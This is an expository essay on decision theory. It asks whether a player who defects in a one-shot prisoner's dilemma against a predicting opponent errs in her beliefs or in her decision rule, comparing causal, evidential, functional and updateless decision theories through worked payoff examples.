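# Is defecting against a predicting cooperator an error of decision theory or of belief?

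## The game, the opponents and the decision theories

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose Rose plays once against an opponent that predicts her choice beforehand and cooperates only if it expects her to cooperate. It expects her to defect, so it defects. Rose also defects and receives 1, while people who cooperate with this opponent normally receive 2. Philosophers disagree about whether Rose made a mistake. Those who think she did disagree about whether the mistake was in her beliefs or in the rule that took her from those beliefs to her choice.

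### The payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) has a homely version of the game. Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and each must either hand over a cap or keep it. If each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2, the payoffs are these, with Rose's first:

| | Bill cooperates (hands over his cap) | Bill defects (keeps his cap) |
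|---|---|---|
| Rose cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Rose defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists use a letter for each payoff. T, the temptation (3), goes to a player who defects against a cooperator. R, the reward (2), goes to each player when both cooperate, and P, the punishment (1), goes to each when both defect. S, the sucker's payoff (0), goes to a player who cooperates against a defector. Any two-player game with this structure in which T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma.

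If Bill hands over his cap, Rose gets 2 by handing over hers and 3 by keeping it. If Bill keeps his, she gets 0 by handing over hers and 1 by keeping it. Defecting gets her 1 more whatever Bill does, which means that it strictly dominates cooperating. Rose needs to know her own payoffs to use this argument, but she doesn't need to know Bill's or have a view about whether he is rational.

A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given move by the other. Here defecting is the best response to either move. In a Nash equilibrium each player's move is a best response to the other's, so neither could gain by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could go from 2 to 3 by defecting. An outcome with one cooperator and one defector is not an equilibrium either, because the cooperator could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual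 defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would.

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, usually get the credit for discovering the game. In 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row to find out whether real players would settle on the equilibrium. The players did not defect in every round. John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this result left open whether defecting would be rational in a single play, because in a long series a player can answer a defection in one round by defecting in the next.

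Rose's game is played only once. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, illustrates what that requires with two embezzlers who are about to flee to separate countries, neither of which will extradite them. They will never be in this situation again, neither can retaliate, and neither cares what anyone will think. Neal's embezzlers also want only money, but it is simpler to let the payoffs measure everything the players care about. If Rose would feel guilty about walking off with both caps, the table should include that guilt. If guilt lowers her payoff for defecting against a cooperator by 1.5, that payoff falls from 3 to 1.5, which is less than the 2 she gets from the exchange. Her payoffs are then those of a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma, and her best response to cooperation is to cooperate. Pointing out that decent people would rather not exploit each other therefore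 doesn't resolve the dilemma, because once the payoffs include such feelings, either they still satisfy T > R > P > S or the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

### Three kinds of opponent

Rose's chance of getting the 3 depends on her opponent. An unconditional cooperator cooperates whatever she does and whatever it expects her to do. A predicting cooperator predicts her move before she makes it, then cooperates if it predicts cooperation and defects otherwise. A twin reaches its move by the same reasoning as Rose, from the same information, so their moves always or nearly always match.

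If Rose defects and her opponent cooperates, she receives 3, which game theorists would call exploitation. She can always exploit an unconditional cooperator by defecting. She can exploit a predicting cooperator only if its prediction is wrong, and a twin only if the twin differs from her in some way.

The predicting cooperator moves before Rose does. By the time she deliberates, it has cooperated or defected, and nothing she does can change that. It is easy to confuse with a copier, which watches Rose move and then makes the same move. Against a copier, Rose gets 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, and her own act causes the difference, so the choice is easy and dominance is irrelevant. If the predictor is good, the results look much the same as with a copier, with cooperators mostly getting 2 and defectors mostly getting 1. Nearly all of the disagreement about Rose arises because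 her move is correlated with the predictor's but cannot affect it.

The predictor can be ordinary and fallible. People often foresee what others will do, and the philosopher David Gauthier based part of his theory of morality on the possibility that others can see a player's intentions. Neal describes statistical predictors that sort people into categories and note what most people in each category have done before. They would be right often enough to cause problems for decision theory, though far from always. Neal thinks that only a simulation of the person's thoughts could predict with near-perfect accuracy.

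### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case for choices against a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Someone faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that the person would take both. The case for taking both is that the contents can no longer change, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. The case for taking one is that people who do so nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 percent favoured taking both boxes and 31 percent favoured taking one. Taking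 both boxes corresponds to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, and taking only the opaque box corresponds to cooperating. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two are the same problem.

### Four decision theories

A decision theory gives a rule for choosing an act based on an agent's beliefs and preferences. Under all the theories discussed here, the agent maximises expected value. For each act, the agent multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome by a probability and adds up the products, then picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probability they use. C₂ and D₂ denote the opponent's cooperating and defecting, A denotes Rose's act, and u denotes her payoff.

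Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the weights are probabilities conditional on the act:

V(A) = P(C₂ | A) × u(A, C₂) + P(D₂ | A) × u(A, D₂)

Rose supposes that she has performed the act, treats this as news about the world, and asks how good the news is. The probabilities are her credences (degrees of belief from 0 to 1) given everything else she knows.

Causal decision theory (CDT) comes in several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. Lewis's uses what he called dependency hypotheses. Each of these is a complete account, K, of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. The agent weights them by credence, without conditioning on the act:

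U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

Since Rose's act has no effect on an opponent who has already moved, the only causal question left open is which move it made, and the sum shrinks to

U(A) = P(C₂) × u(A, C₂) + P(D₂) × u(A, D₂)

The sums for cooperating and defecting now use the same two credences. If the opponent were a copier, which moves second, a follower of CDT would give nearly all the weight to the hypothesis "it will do whatever I do" and would cooperate, so following CDT does not always mean defecting.

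Rose believes that the predictor is right nine times in ten, whether people cooperate or defect, and before deciding, she thinks she is equally likely to do either. Her credence that the predictor has cooperated is therefore 0.5. Conditional on her cooperating it is 0.9, and conditional on her defecting it is 0.1. By the evidential formula, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. By the causal formula, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Rose should therefore cooperate by the evidential formula but defect by the causal one, given the same beliefs and payoffs.

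The causal result holds for any credence q that the opponent has cooperated, not just 0.5. Cooperating is worth 2q and defecting 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by exactly 1, as the dominance argument implies. The evidential result depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability r, cooperating is worth 2r and defecting 3 − 2r, so cooperating is better only when r is above 0.75. In Newcomb's problem, Neal calculates, the threshold is just 0.5005, because a million dollars is so much larger than the thousand a person gives up. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the opponent's cooperation is worth only twice what Rose gains by defecting, so the evidence has to be much stronger.

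Functional decision theory (FDT) is a newer rival. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision procedure as something like a mathematical function, which more than one physical system can compute. Two working calculators given the same sum will show the same answer, though neither influences the other. This is a logical dependence, because both results follow from the same computation. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. Facing her twin, Rose would reason that they will both cooperate if her reasoning leads to cooperation, which gets her 2, and both defect if it leads to defection, which gets her 1. On this view, an accurate predictor has a model of her procedure, and the model's output varies with hers. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*,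 describe FDT as close in structure to CDT, except that it counts logical dependences as well as causal ones.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) began with a blog post by Wei Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which puts the reader in the position of an algorithm that knows its own source code and must decide what to output for a given input. In the later formulation in LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent chooses a policy, which is a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation. It chooses the policy that looks best by the beliefs it held before observing anything, and follows it even when an agent that had updated on the observation would prefer something else. Rose observes nothing before she moves, so in her game a policy is just an act. If she could see her opponent's move first and followed UDT, she would still judge plans such as "cooperate if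 I see cooperation" by how good they looked before she saw it. UDT and FDT also evaluate consequences differently. Dai's version is closer to EDT's use of conditional probabilities, while Yudkowsky and Soares adapt the causal machinery of CDT for FDT. They also prefer agents to choose among policies, but define FDT over single acts for simplicity.

### What might have gone wrong

Whether Rose would have got 2 by cooperating in the opening case depends on what is held fixed. If the opponent had still defected, cooperating would have brought her 0. If the prediction had changed with her choice, cooperating would have brought her 2. People who think Rose lost something by defecting let the prediction vary, while those who think she lost nothing hold the opponent's move fixed.

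Rose may have defected because of a false belief. She may have taken her opponent for an unconditional cooperator and expected to collect 3. Under all four theories, she should defect given that belief, so a fault in her rule isn't needed to explain her choice. Or she may have known that the opponent was a predictor but badly underrated its accuracy. If she thought it was right only six times in ten, she should have defected even under EDT, since 0.6 is below the threshold.

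Suppose instead that she knew the opponent predicts her choice, knew how accurately, and defected on causal grounds. An evidential or functional decision theorist will then blame her decision rule, because she knew enough to see that defectors end up with 1 and cooperators with 2, but the rule made no use of that information.

A causal theorist will say that Rose made no error. Her opponent had defected, so defecting got her 1 instead of 0. On this view, she was unlucky to meet someone who rewards people for an irrational choice. Ordinary equilibrium theory seems to support this answer. According to the encyclopedia article *Game Theory*, players are in equilibrium when each acts optimally on correct beliefs, so an outcome outside equilibrium means that someone chose badly or misperceived the situation. Mutual defection is the equilibrium of the table. But this support is weaker than it seems,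 because the table leaves out the fact that one player's move depends on a prediction of the other's.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formally separates rule from belief, using one variable for the theory an agent follows and another for the agent's subjective model of the world. Different combinations of the two can produce the same act, so Rose's defection alone does not show which combination produced it. The hard case for this division is a dependence belief, a belief about how the opponent's move would have differed had Rose's own move differed. The causal theorist James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, holds that the theories agree on how to value prospects and differ over "the correct epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. Described this way, the dispute sounds like one about beliefs, since everyone maximises expected value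 and Rose's fault, if she has one, lies in what she supposed would have happened had she cooperated. Yudkowsky and Soares accept Joyce's description but resist that reading of it. They write that the imagined scenarios in which an agent tries out each act are not beliefs but instruments that the agent builds out of beliefs, and that the decision theory must specify how to build them.

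## How an error of belief differs from an error in the decision rule

A critic who blames only Rose's beliefs or only her decision rule must be able to judge the two separately. In *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno (2013) makes this possible by defining a choice as rational if it is optimal given the chooser's preferences and beliefs. Under this definition, Rose's choice is rational if, according to her beliefs, no other available act would have led to an outcome she prefers.

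This definition of rational choice is easy to satisfy. In 2011 Harold Camping, the president of a Christian radio station in California, predicted that God's elect would rise to heaven on May 21. Some of his followers gave up their jobs, sold their homes and spent large sums on publicising the date. They believed him and presumably wanted to be among the elect, so their choices were rational by this definition. Bonanno's invented example of Bob also qualifies. Bob smokes two packets a day because he thinks he shares the immunity to lung cancer of his grandfather, who smoked heavily and died at 98, free of cancer. To call Bob irrational, a critic has to challenge the belief itself, for instance by pointing out that one long-lived relative is poor evidence of immunity. Economists generally think beliefs can be criticised in this way, but preferences cannot.

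Bob's choice is rational given his beliefs, but his belief is unreasonable given his evidence. A belief can also be reasonable but false. In another of Bonanno's examples, Ann wants hot water and faces two taps whose hot and cold labels are swapped. She turns the one marked hot and gets cold water. The other tap would have given her hot water, but she had no reason to think so, and Bonanno sees nothing irrational in what she did. Whether her choice was rational depends on what she believed each tap would do.

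Bonanno then puts the same mistake into a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A player thinks she is in the ordinary game, but her opponent is a computer programmed to make the same move she does. The computer receives her move as input rather than predicting it, so cooperating would cause it to cooperate and get her 2. She believes that her opponent will defect, and that it would still defect if she cooperated. Given those beliefs, she is right to defect, and she gets 1.

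Her first belief is true, since she defects and the computer defects, as she expected. Only the second is false, and because of it she gets 1 instead of 2. If she had known about the program, cooperating would have been the right choice even under CDT, so her loss comes entirely from a false belief, whichever decision theory is correct.

### The opponent's move and what it depends on

Her first belief was about what the opponent would do, and her second, a dependence belief, was about how the opponent's move would differ if hers did. Under CDT, if a player takes the two moves to be causally independent, beliefs of the first kind cannot affect her choice, because defecting has an expected utility 1 higher than cooperating, however likely she thinks the opponent is to cooperate.

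In other prisoner's dilemmas, the advantage of defecting varies but never disappears. In the version in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox* (Collins 2022), a lone confessor goes free while the silent partner serves ten years, two silent prisoners serve one year each, and two confessors serve five each. Confessing therefore shortens a prisoner's sentence by one year if her partner stays silent and by five if her partner confesses. The expected reduction lies between one and five years, depending on how likely she thinks her partner is to confess, so she should confess whatever she believes about her partner. A causal theorist who misjudges what her partner will do may get a worse result than she expected, but she would also have defected if her belief had been correct.

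Dependence beliefs are another matter. Let a be a player's credence that the opponent would cooperate if she cooperated, and b her credence that it would cooperate if she defected. Then

value of cooperating = 2a

value of defecting = 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b

lead of defecting = 1 − 2(a − b)

The choice depends only on the gap between a and b. If the two are equal, defecting leads by 1, as before. If a exceeds b by more than one half, cooperating is better. The player who didn't know about the computer had both a and b at 0. If someone had persuaded her that her opponent was kind-hearted and would cooperate regardless, both would have risen to 1 and she would still have defected. To change her choice, that person would have had to raise a and leave b low.

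The formula does not specify how a and b are determined. A causal theorist who thinks that neither move influences the other sets a equal to b. An evidential theorist uses the conditional probabilities, which for Rose's predictor were 0.9 and 0.1. The difference is then 0.8, and cooperating is better.

Suppose a player believes that her opponent will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, so she cooperates and expects to get 2. Her a is 1 and her b is 0, and her choice is rational by the basic definition. Bonanno's central observation is that anyone who maintains that cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma is irrational must therefore find something wrong with her beliefs.

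### Two defectors

Iris and Maud each play once against a perfect predictor, and both defect. The predictor foresaw this and defected against both, so each gets 1.

Iris expected a payoff of 3. She believed her opponent cooperated unconditionally, perhaps because she had only ever seen it cooperate. Given that belief, she should defect under CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT. She can tell from her payoff that her belief was false.

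Maud knew that her opponent was a perfect predictor and would foresee her defection, so she expected to get 1 when she defected. She says she would do it again, because the opponent had already defected and cooperating would have got her 0. Nothing that happened contradicts her beliefs. Collins defends players like her, arguing that two prisoners who confess and serve five years each have brought about a foreseeable outcome through no fault in their reasoning, since neither could control what the other did. Anyone who disagrees has to criticise either Maud's decision rule or her dependence belief that the predictor would have defected even if she had cooperated.

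Whether Iris got 1 instead of 2 because of her false belief depends on her decision rule. Suppose someone tells her the truth about her opponent early enough for the predictor to take the conversation into account. If she follows EDT, she now cooperates, the predictor foresees it, and she gets 2. If she follows CDT, she is now in the same position as Maud, who expects 1, defects and gets 1. Correcting the CDT player's belief spares her a disappointment but doesn't raise her payoff, so her false belief was an error but not the reason she got 1 instead of 2.

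### What the independence conditions require

Many game theorists would restrict what a player may believe about dependence. Bonanno states this restriction in two ways.

In one version, the moves that a player regards as possible for her opponent must stay the same when she supposes that she had chosen a different move. A cooperator violates this condition if she is sure that her opponent has cooperated too, but thinks that the opponent would defect on the supposition that she defects. She regards the opponent's defection as possible only when she supposes that she defects herself.

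The other version requires the player to believe that the two moves are causally independent. This means that in the situation most like the actual one except that she moves differently, her opponent still makes the same move. She can meet this condition even if her belief is false. The player facing the computer met it. Bonanno shows that anyone who meets the causal version also meets the first version, and that a slightly weaker causal version is equivalent to the first. For games in which the players choose without seeing each other's moves, he finds no relevant conceptual difference between the two approaches.

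The first version is weaker than it looks once a player has degrees of belief. Suppose Rose thinks the predictor may cooperate or defect, whichever move she imagines making. She passes the test even if her credence that it cooperates is 0.9 when she imagines one move and 0.1 when she imagines the other. To rule this out, a theorist has to require equal probabilities, a = b. Bonanno reports that the economist Hyun Song Shin did so in 1992, with an axiom that a player who considers another move keeps the same probabilities for what everyone else does.

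More often, the independence assumption is implicit. In the usual definition, which comes from the game theorist Robert Aumann, a player is rational if she does not believe that some other strategy would have been strictly better. This definition compares her moves while holding her beliefs about her opponents fixed, so it assumes that their behaviour does not depend on her move. Oliver Board dropped that assumption in 2006. For each move, he considered the nearest situation in which the player makes it, and he let the opponent's behaviour differ between these situations. He called a player causally rational if, given her beliefs about those situations, no other move would have a higher payoff. Players who both cooperate can be rational in this sense. Board's main result is that his definition agrees with the usual one exactly when the causal independence condition holds.

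Bonanno works through an example in Board's terms that reverses the mistake about the computer. A player cooperates because she believes that her opponent has cooperated but would have defected if she had. In fact, the opponent would have cooperated either way, so she gets 2 when she could have had 3 by defecting. Her choice was rational given her beliefs, and the loss came from her false belief that the opponent's choice depended on hers.

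The case for cooperating requires judging each act by the beliefs that go with it, and letting beliefs shift with the act is not enough to ensure this. In 2004, Eduardo Zambrano proposed judging both a player's actual move and an alternative by the beliefs she would have had if she had chosen the alternative. If Maud had cooperated, she would have believed that the predictor had cooperated, and by that belief defecting gets 3 and cooperating 2, so her defection passes the test. A cooperator fails, because if she had defected she would have believed that the predictor had defected, and by that belief defecting gets 1 and cooperating 0. Zambrano's test changes the beliefs but applies the same ones to both acts, and defecting always wins when both acts are judged by the same beliefs about the opponent.

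The independence conditions also rely on a notion of the situation "most like" the actual one, which the standard theory of such conditionals does not specify. Bonanno illustrates this with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his friends, many of them level-headed and afraid of heights, went crazy at once. Supposing one change in a situation often requires supposing others, and the logic of conditionals does not determine which.

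### Whether a rational player must accept independence

Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, treats independence as part of what a normal-form game is, meaning a game that a table of strategies and payoffs describes in full. On his view, writing down the table therefore settles that the players' choices are independent. The player considers hypotheses about the opponent, each of which fixes the chance of each of the opponent's moves, and that chance is the same whatever the player does. How likely she finds each hypothesis may depend heavily on what she expects herself to do, but the chances within each hypothesis do not.

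Harper's own example is not a prisoner's dilemma. One player chooses between two rows:

| | Opponent picks left | Opponent picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom row | 10 | 2 |

The numbers are the first player's payoffs. The opponent's payoffs make left the best reply to the top row and right the best reply to the bottom row, and the first player is certain that the opponent will make the best reply to her move. Under EDT she should choose the top row, because she expects 3 from it and only 2 from the bottom row. Under CDT she should choose the bottom row, which is better in both columns. Harper holds that this is the correct choice even though the player is sure that two of the four cells will never come up. To leave those cells out of her reasoning, she would have to know that the chances of the opponent's moves depend on her own move, and the game excludes that.

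Harper adds in a footnote that the prisoner's dilemma is different. A self-interested opponent's best response to either move is to defect, so a player who expects a best response expects defection whatever she does. EDT then agrees with CDT that she should defect. The two theories disagree only if the players' moves are correlated for some other reason, such as a prediction or a similarity between the players.

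Robert Stalnaker also takes independence to be part of the game, but concludes less from it. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), he explains that the structure of a game ensures that one player's choosing differently could not have influenced another's choice. This doesn't settle whether one choice is evidence of the other. A third party may rationally treat what the first player does as a sign of what the second will do, and Stalnaker thinks only someone who confused causal with evidential reasoning would forbid this in general.

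On the other side are arguments from predictability and likeness. Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, described the prisoner's dilemma as a symmetrical version of Newcomb's problem. He took the assumption that one party can predict the other, applied it to both players, treated one as a leader and the other as a follower, and offered the result as a way out of the dilemma. The philosopher Lawrence Davis argued from symmetry in 1977 and again in 1985. His aim, as Reiner (1995), in *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes it, was to show that under certain conditions reason prescribes cooperation in a game the players play only once. Arguments of this kind start from the premise that both players are rational and face the same choice, so whatever one concludes, the other will conclude too. That leaves mutual cooperation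 and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better. (Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality is a relative of this argument.)

Collins considers a probabilistic version, in which Andrea needs only a good chance that the two prisoners' decisions will match. With Collins's prison terms, she should stay silent if that chance is above about 71 percent. Collins rejects this argument for two reasons. First, if Andrea reasons her way to silence, she should then notice that switching to a confession would save her the remaining year. Second, Collins writes that the calculation relies on the false assumption that one prisoner's decision is conditional on the other's.

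Neither reason would persuade a supporter of symmetry. Andrea saves the year only if her partner still stays silent when she switches, and that independence is what is in dispute. The calculation uses the probability of one decision given the other, which can be high even when neither affects the other, as Stalnaker's remark about third parties shows. Collins could give the good reply that Andrea ought not to choose by such probabilities, but that would be an objection to her decision rule, not to her estimate of how often two such prisoners match.

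Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green looked for a coherent way to hold both halves of the symmetry argument. According to Bonanno, they distinguish what a player believes possible from what the laws of nature allow, and suggest that those laws could make it necessary that two players choose alike without either choice causing the other. Their model is a phenomenon in quantum mechanics that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen described, in which measurements on two separated particles give matching results although neither measurement seems to cause the other. If two identical players were related like that, a player could consistently believe both that her choice has no influence on her opponent's and that the two choices will match. Bonanno notes that this interpretation may be controversial. Any opponent Rose might meet would also be very different, but the example only has to show that the two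 beliefs are compatible.

A common cause can also correlate the players' choices, without quantum mechanics. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* proposes a kind of equilibrium that allows such correlation, and in the prisoner's dilemma the best of these equilibria for both players is mutual cooperation. The players think that something earlier has shaped both decisions, not that their acts influence each other.

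Bonanno's last section relies on this idea and on a comparison with three-player games. Aumann pointed out that if players 1 and 2 both went to business school, player 3 may reasonably expect them to act alike, even if player 3 doesn't know what business schools teach and the two act independently. Game theorists widely accept such beliefs about other people, so Bonanno asks why player 1 should not hold one about herself and her opponent. He concludes that such a belief might be implausible but isn't necessarily irrational.

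Bonanno's comparison supports believing in the correlation, but it does not show that it is reasonable for player 1 to act on it. Player 3 treats the correlation as information about two strangers and does not have to decide which of player 1's options is best, whereas player 1 wants to use it to choose. Causal theorists accept that believing in the correlation is reasonable but deny that acting on it is. Bonanno's defense of the cooperator against the charge that her beliefs must be irrational also gives no reason to think that Maud's are irrational.

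### Changing one thing at a time

We can sort out many cases by asking whether a player who defected would have done better with a different rule and the same beliefs, and then whether she would have done better with the same rule and true beliefs in place of her false ones. As with Iris, either change has to come early enough for a predictor to foresee its effects.

The test works only if a player's beliefs can stay the same while her choice varies. In most formal models of games they can't, because a player who has chosen an act also believes that she has chosen it. Bonanno prefers models that describe what a player believes before she chooses and include no belief about what she will do. In such a model, two players can have all the same beliefs while only one of them chooses rationally. He cites several philosophers in support, including Isaac Levi, who wrote that "deliberation crowds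 out prediction".

The player who didn't know about the computer made an error of belief. Given what she believed, she should defect under every theory, so a new decision rule would not have helped. If she had known the truth, she would have cooperated under any of them. Suppose instead that a player knows her opponent will copy her move and defects anyway, because she reasons that defecting is better whatever the opponent does. She has no false beliefs about the opponent, and with the same beliefs she would have cooperated and got 2 under any of the four theories. Her error is in her decision rule. She applied the dominance argument where her own move causes her opponent's, which no one in this dispute would defend.

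Against a perfect predictor the test gives these results:

| What the player believes | She follows CDT | She follows EDT or FDT |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent cooperates regardless | Defects, gets 1 | Defects, gets 1 |
| The opponent predicts her perfectly | Defects, gets 1 | Cooperates, gets 2 |

If Iris follows EDT or FDT, she gets 2 once her belief is right, so the error was in her belief. If she follows CDT, correcting her belief or changing her rule helps only if she does both, and it would be arbitrary to attribute the lost payoff to one of them. Maud is in the bottom left. She would get 2 by changing her rule, so her error seems clearly to be in the rule.

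The case is clear only if "the opponent predicts her perfectly" fully states Maud's relevant beliefs. She also thinks that the predictor would have defected even if she had cooperated, and Bonanno's approach treats this as a belief like any other. On that approach, everyone follows the same rule, weighing payoffs by what each act would bring, and people differ over the values of a and b. Maud's are both 0. Given those values, she has no reason to cooperate, so if she made a mistake, it was in her estimate of a. Spohn also places the error in her beliefs. He extends the agent's causal picture of her situation to include her own present and future decisions, and argues that this lets her justify taking one box, and cooperating, "without assuming causal mystery". On his account, Maud would need a better model of her situation but not a different rule.

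Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, treat calculating a and b from Maud's beliefs about the predictor as part of the decision theory. The essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* does the same. It describes how a follower of CDT sets the value of her own act in a causal diagram and calculates the payoff from that, and it treats the results as a defect of the theory. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* similarly traces the standard answers of game theory to a rule about the direct physical consequences of one's own local act. On this view, all of Maud's beliefs are true, and only her decision rule can be at fault.

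The wording of a theory sometimes doesn't show whether a disagreement is about beliefs or about the decision rule. Allan Gibbard and Harper's early and influential version of CDT weighs each payoff by the probability that it would follow if the agent were to perform the act. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that on one plausible reading of that "if", the theory agrees with EDT. Harper warned that the formula matches the game-theoretic solution only if the agent does not backtrack, which would mean reasoning from her act to what must have happened earlier for her to perform it. "If I were to cooperate, the predictor would have foreseen it" is an example of backtracking. Two people could use the formula, agree on every fact about the predictor and still choose differently because they read the conditional differently. The formula doesn't settle whether that reading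 belongs to the agent's beliefs or to her rule. Keith DeRose, whom Bonanno cites with approval, argues that people deliberate with plain conditionals such as "if I leave at four, I will not be stuck in traffic". Maud would accept the plain conditional "if I cooperate, the predictor has cooperated", since she thinks the predictor is never wrong, but she doesn't think this is a reason to cooperate.

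There is some reason to think that Maud and her evidential critics disagree about the decision rule. Ann could find out about the taps by turning one, and Iris found out about her opponent from a payoff of 1. Maud and her critics already agree on how accurate the predictor is and when it moved, and they agree that nothing she does can change its move. They would make the same forecasts for the next thousand players. More games of this kind would not bring them closer to agreement, because no one will ever observe what the predictor would have done if a player who defected had cooperated. Some philosophers have nevertheless tried to show that Maud's view is a mistaken belief by offering her bets on it.

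## Opponents who cooperate regardless and opponents who cooperate on a prediction

If Maud knew that her opponent was an unconditional cooperator, she and her critics would agree that she should defect. Her credences that it would cooperate if she cooperated (a) and if she defected (b) would both be 1, so cooperating would be worth 2 and defecting 3.

All four theories recommend defecting here. Under CDT this follows from dominance. Under EDT, learning that she had defected would give an agent no reason to expect a worse opponent, because she is certain that it cooperates either way. Under FDT, an agent who imagines her decision procedure giving a different output also imagines changes to "all and only those things" that depend on that output, as Yudkowsky and Soares put it. An unconditional cooperator's move doesn't depend on it, so the move stays the same. *Functional Decision Theory in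 an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likewise describes an FDT agent that cooperates with its twin but stops cooperating with an opponent that doesn't share its decision function, such as a follower of CDT.

Under UDT, she should also defect against an unconditional cooperator if none of the opponents she could have met would base their choice on how she treats unconditional cooperators. Suppose instead that one in ten of her possible opponents is an unconditional cooperator, and the other nine cooperate only with people who they predict would cooperate with everyone, including unconditional cooperators. A policy of cooperating with everyone gets her 2. A policy of defecting against unconditional cooperators gets her 3 one time in ten and at most 1 the rest of the time, for an average of at most 1.2. A follower of UDT would therefore cooperate even with an opponent she recognised as an unconditional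 cooperator.

A player who knowingly exploits an unconditional cooperator therefore has no false belief about her opponent, breaks none of the four rules, and receives the payoff of 3 she expected.

### Exploiting bad play

In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore argued that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He objected to theories in which each player assumes that the other reasons as she does. Such a player risks becoming like a bridge expert who usually loses, but explains that the play was correct and would have won against opponents who also played correctly.

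Barasz, Christiano and colleagues quote this passage with approval in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), although they disagree with Binmore's view that all cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is irrational. Both sides can agree that an unconditional cooperator plays badly. It gets 0 against anyone who defects, and because its move never depends on theirs, it gives them no reason to cooperate.

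Gauthier and Peter Danielson, two of the best-known defenders of conditional cooperation, disagreed about how to treat an opponent who cooperates regardless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier's "constrained maximiser" cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return. Danielson added the condition that the other player would defect if the maximiser defected. In computer versions, both strategies cooperate with copies of themselves and with each other, and both defect against unconditional defectors. Against an unconditional cooperator, Gauthier's strategy cooperates and gets 2, while Danielson's defects and gets 3. Gauthier's condition concerns only a, while Danielson's concerns the gap between a and b, which also determines how the expected values compare.

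Many people feel that there is something wrong with taking the 3. Barasz and colleagues suspect that this comes from picturing the opponent as a person. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect her friends. The virus has a "choice" too, since it could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of starting a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates unconditionally, yet nobody thinks she owes it cooperation in return, which would mean going out and spreading it. Barasz and colleagues admit that the example is facetious, but add that if a virus could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with it.

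### Taking sympathy out of the example

A virus is an odd sort of player, and human opponents attract sympathy. In *The True Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Yudkowsky looks for an opponent that is clearly an agent but whose interests nobody would want to serve. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and only substance S can cure it. Humanity can obtain S only by working with a being from another dimension that cares about nothing except the number of paperclips in its own universe, and that can make paperclips from S. The two will meet once. Each can seize some extra S for itself, but doing so destroys part of the supply. The results are:

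| | It cooperates | It defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity cooperates | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humanity defects | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

The human payoffs are the usual 3, 2, 1 and 0, measured in billions of lives. The paperclip maker feels neither pleasure nor pain, so defecting can't make it suffer.

Yudkowsky objects to the usual story of two prisoners because readers can't really pretend to be selfish. Concern for the other player belongs in the payoffs, as guilt does, and moderate concern is enough to remove the dilemma. If Rose values each unit of Bill's payoff half as much as a unit of her own, keeping her cap and handing it over are equally good for her, whatever Bill does. If she values his payoff any more than that, she should hand the cap over, even if she knows he will cooperate regardless.

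In the comments, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that students misunderstand the rule about including such concern in the payoffs, however often their teachers repeat it. Yudkowsky replied that this was why students needed an example in which the numbers actually match what people care about.

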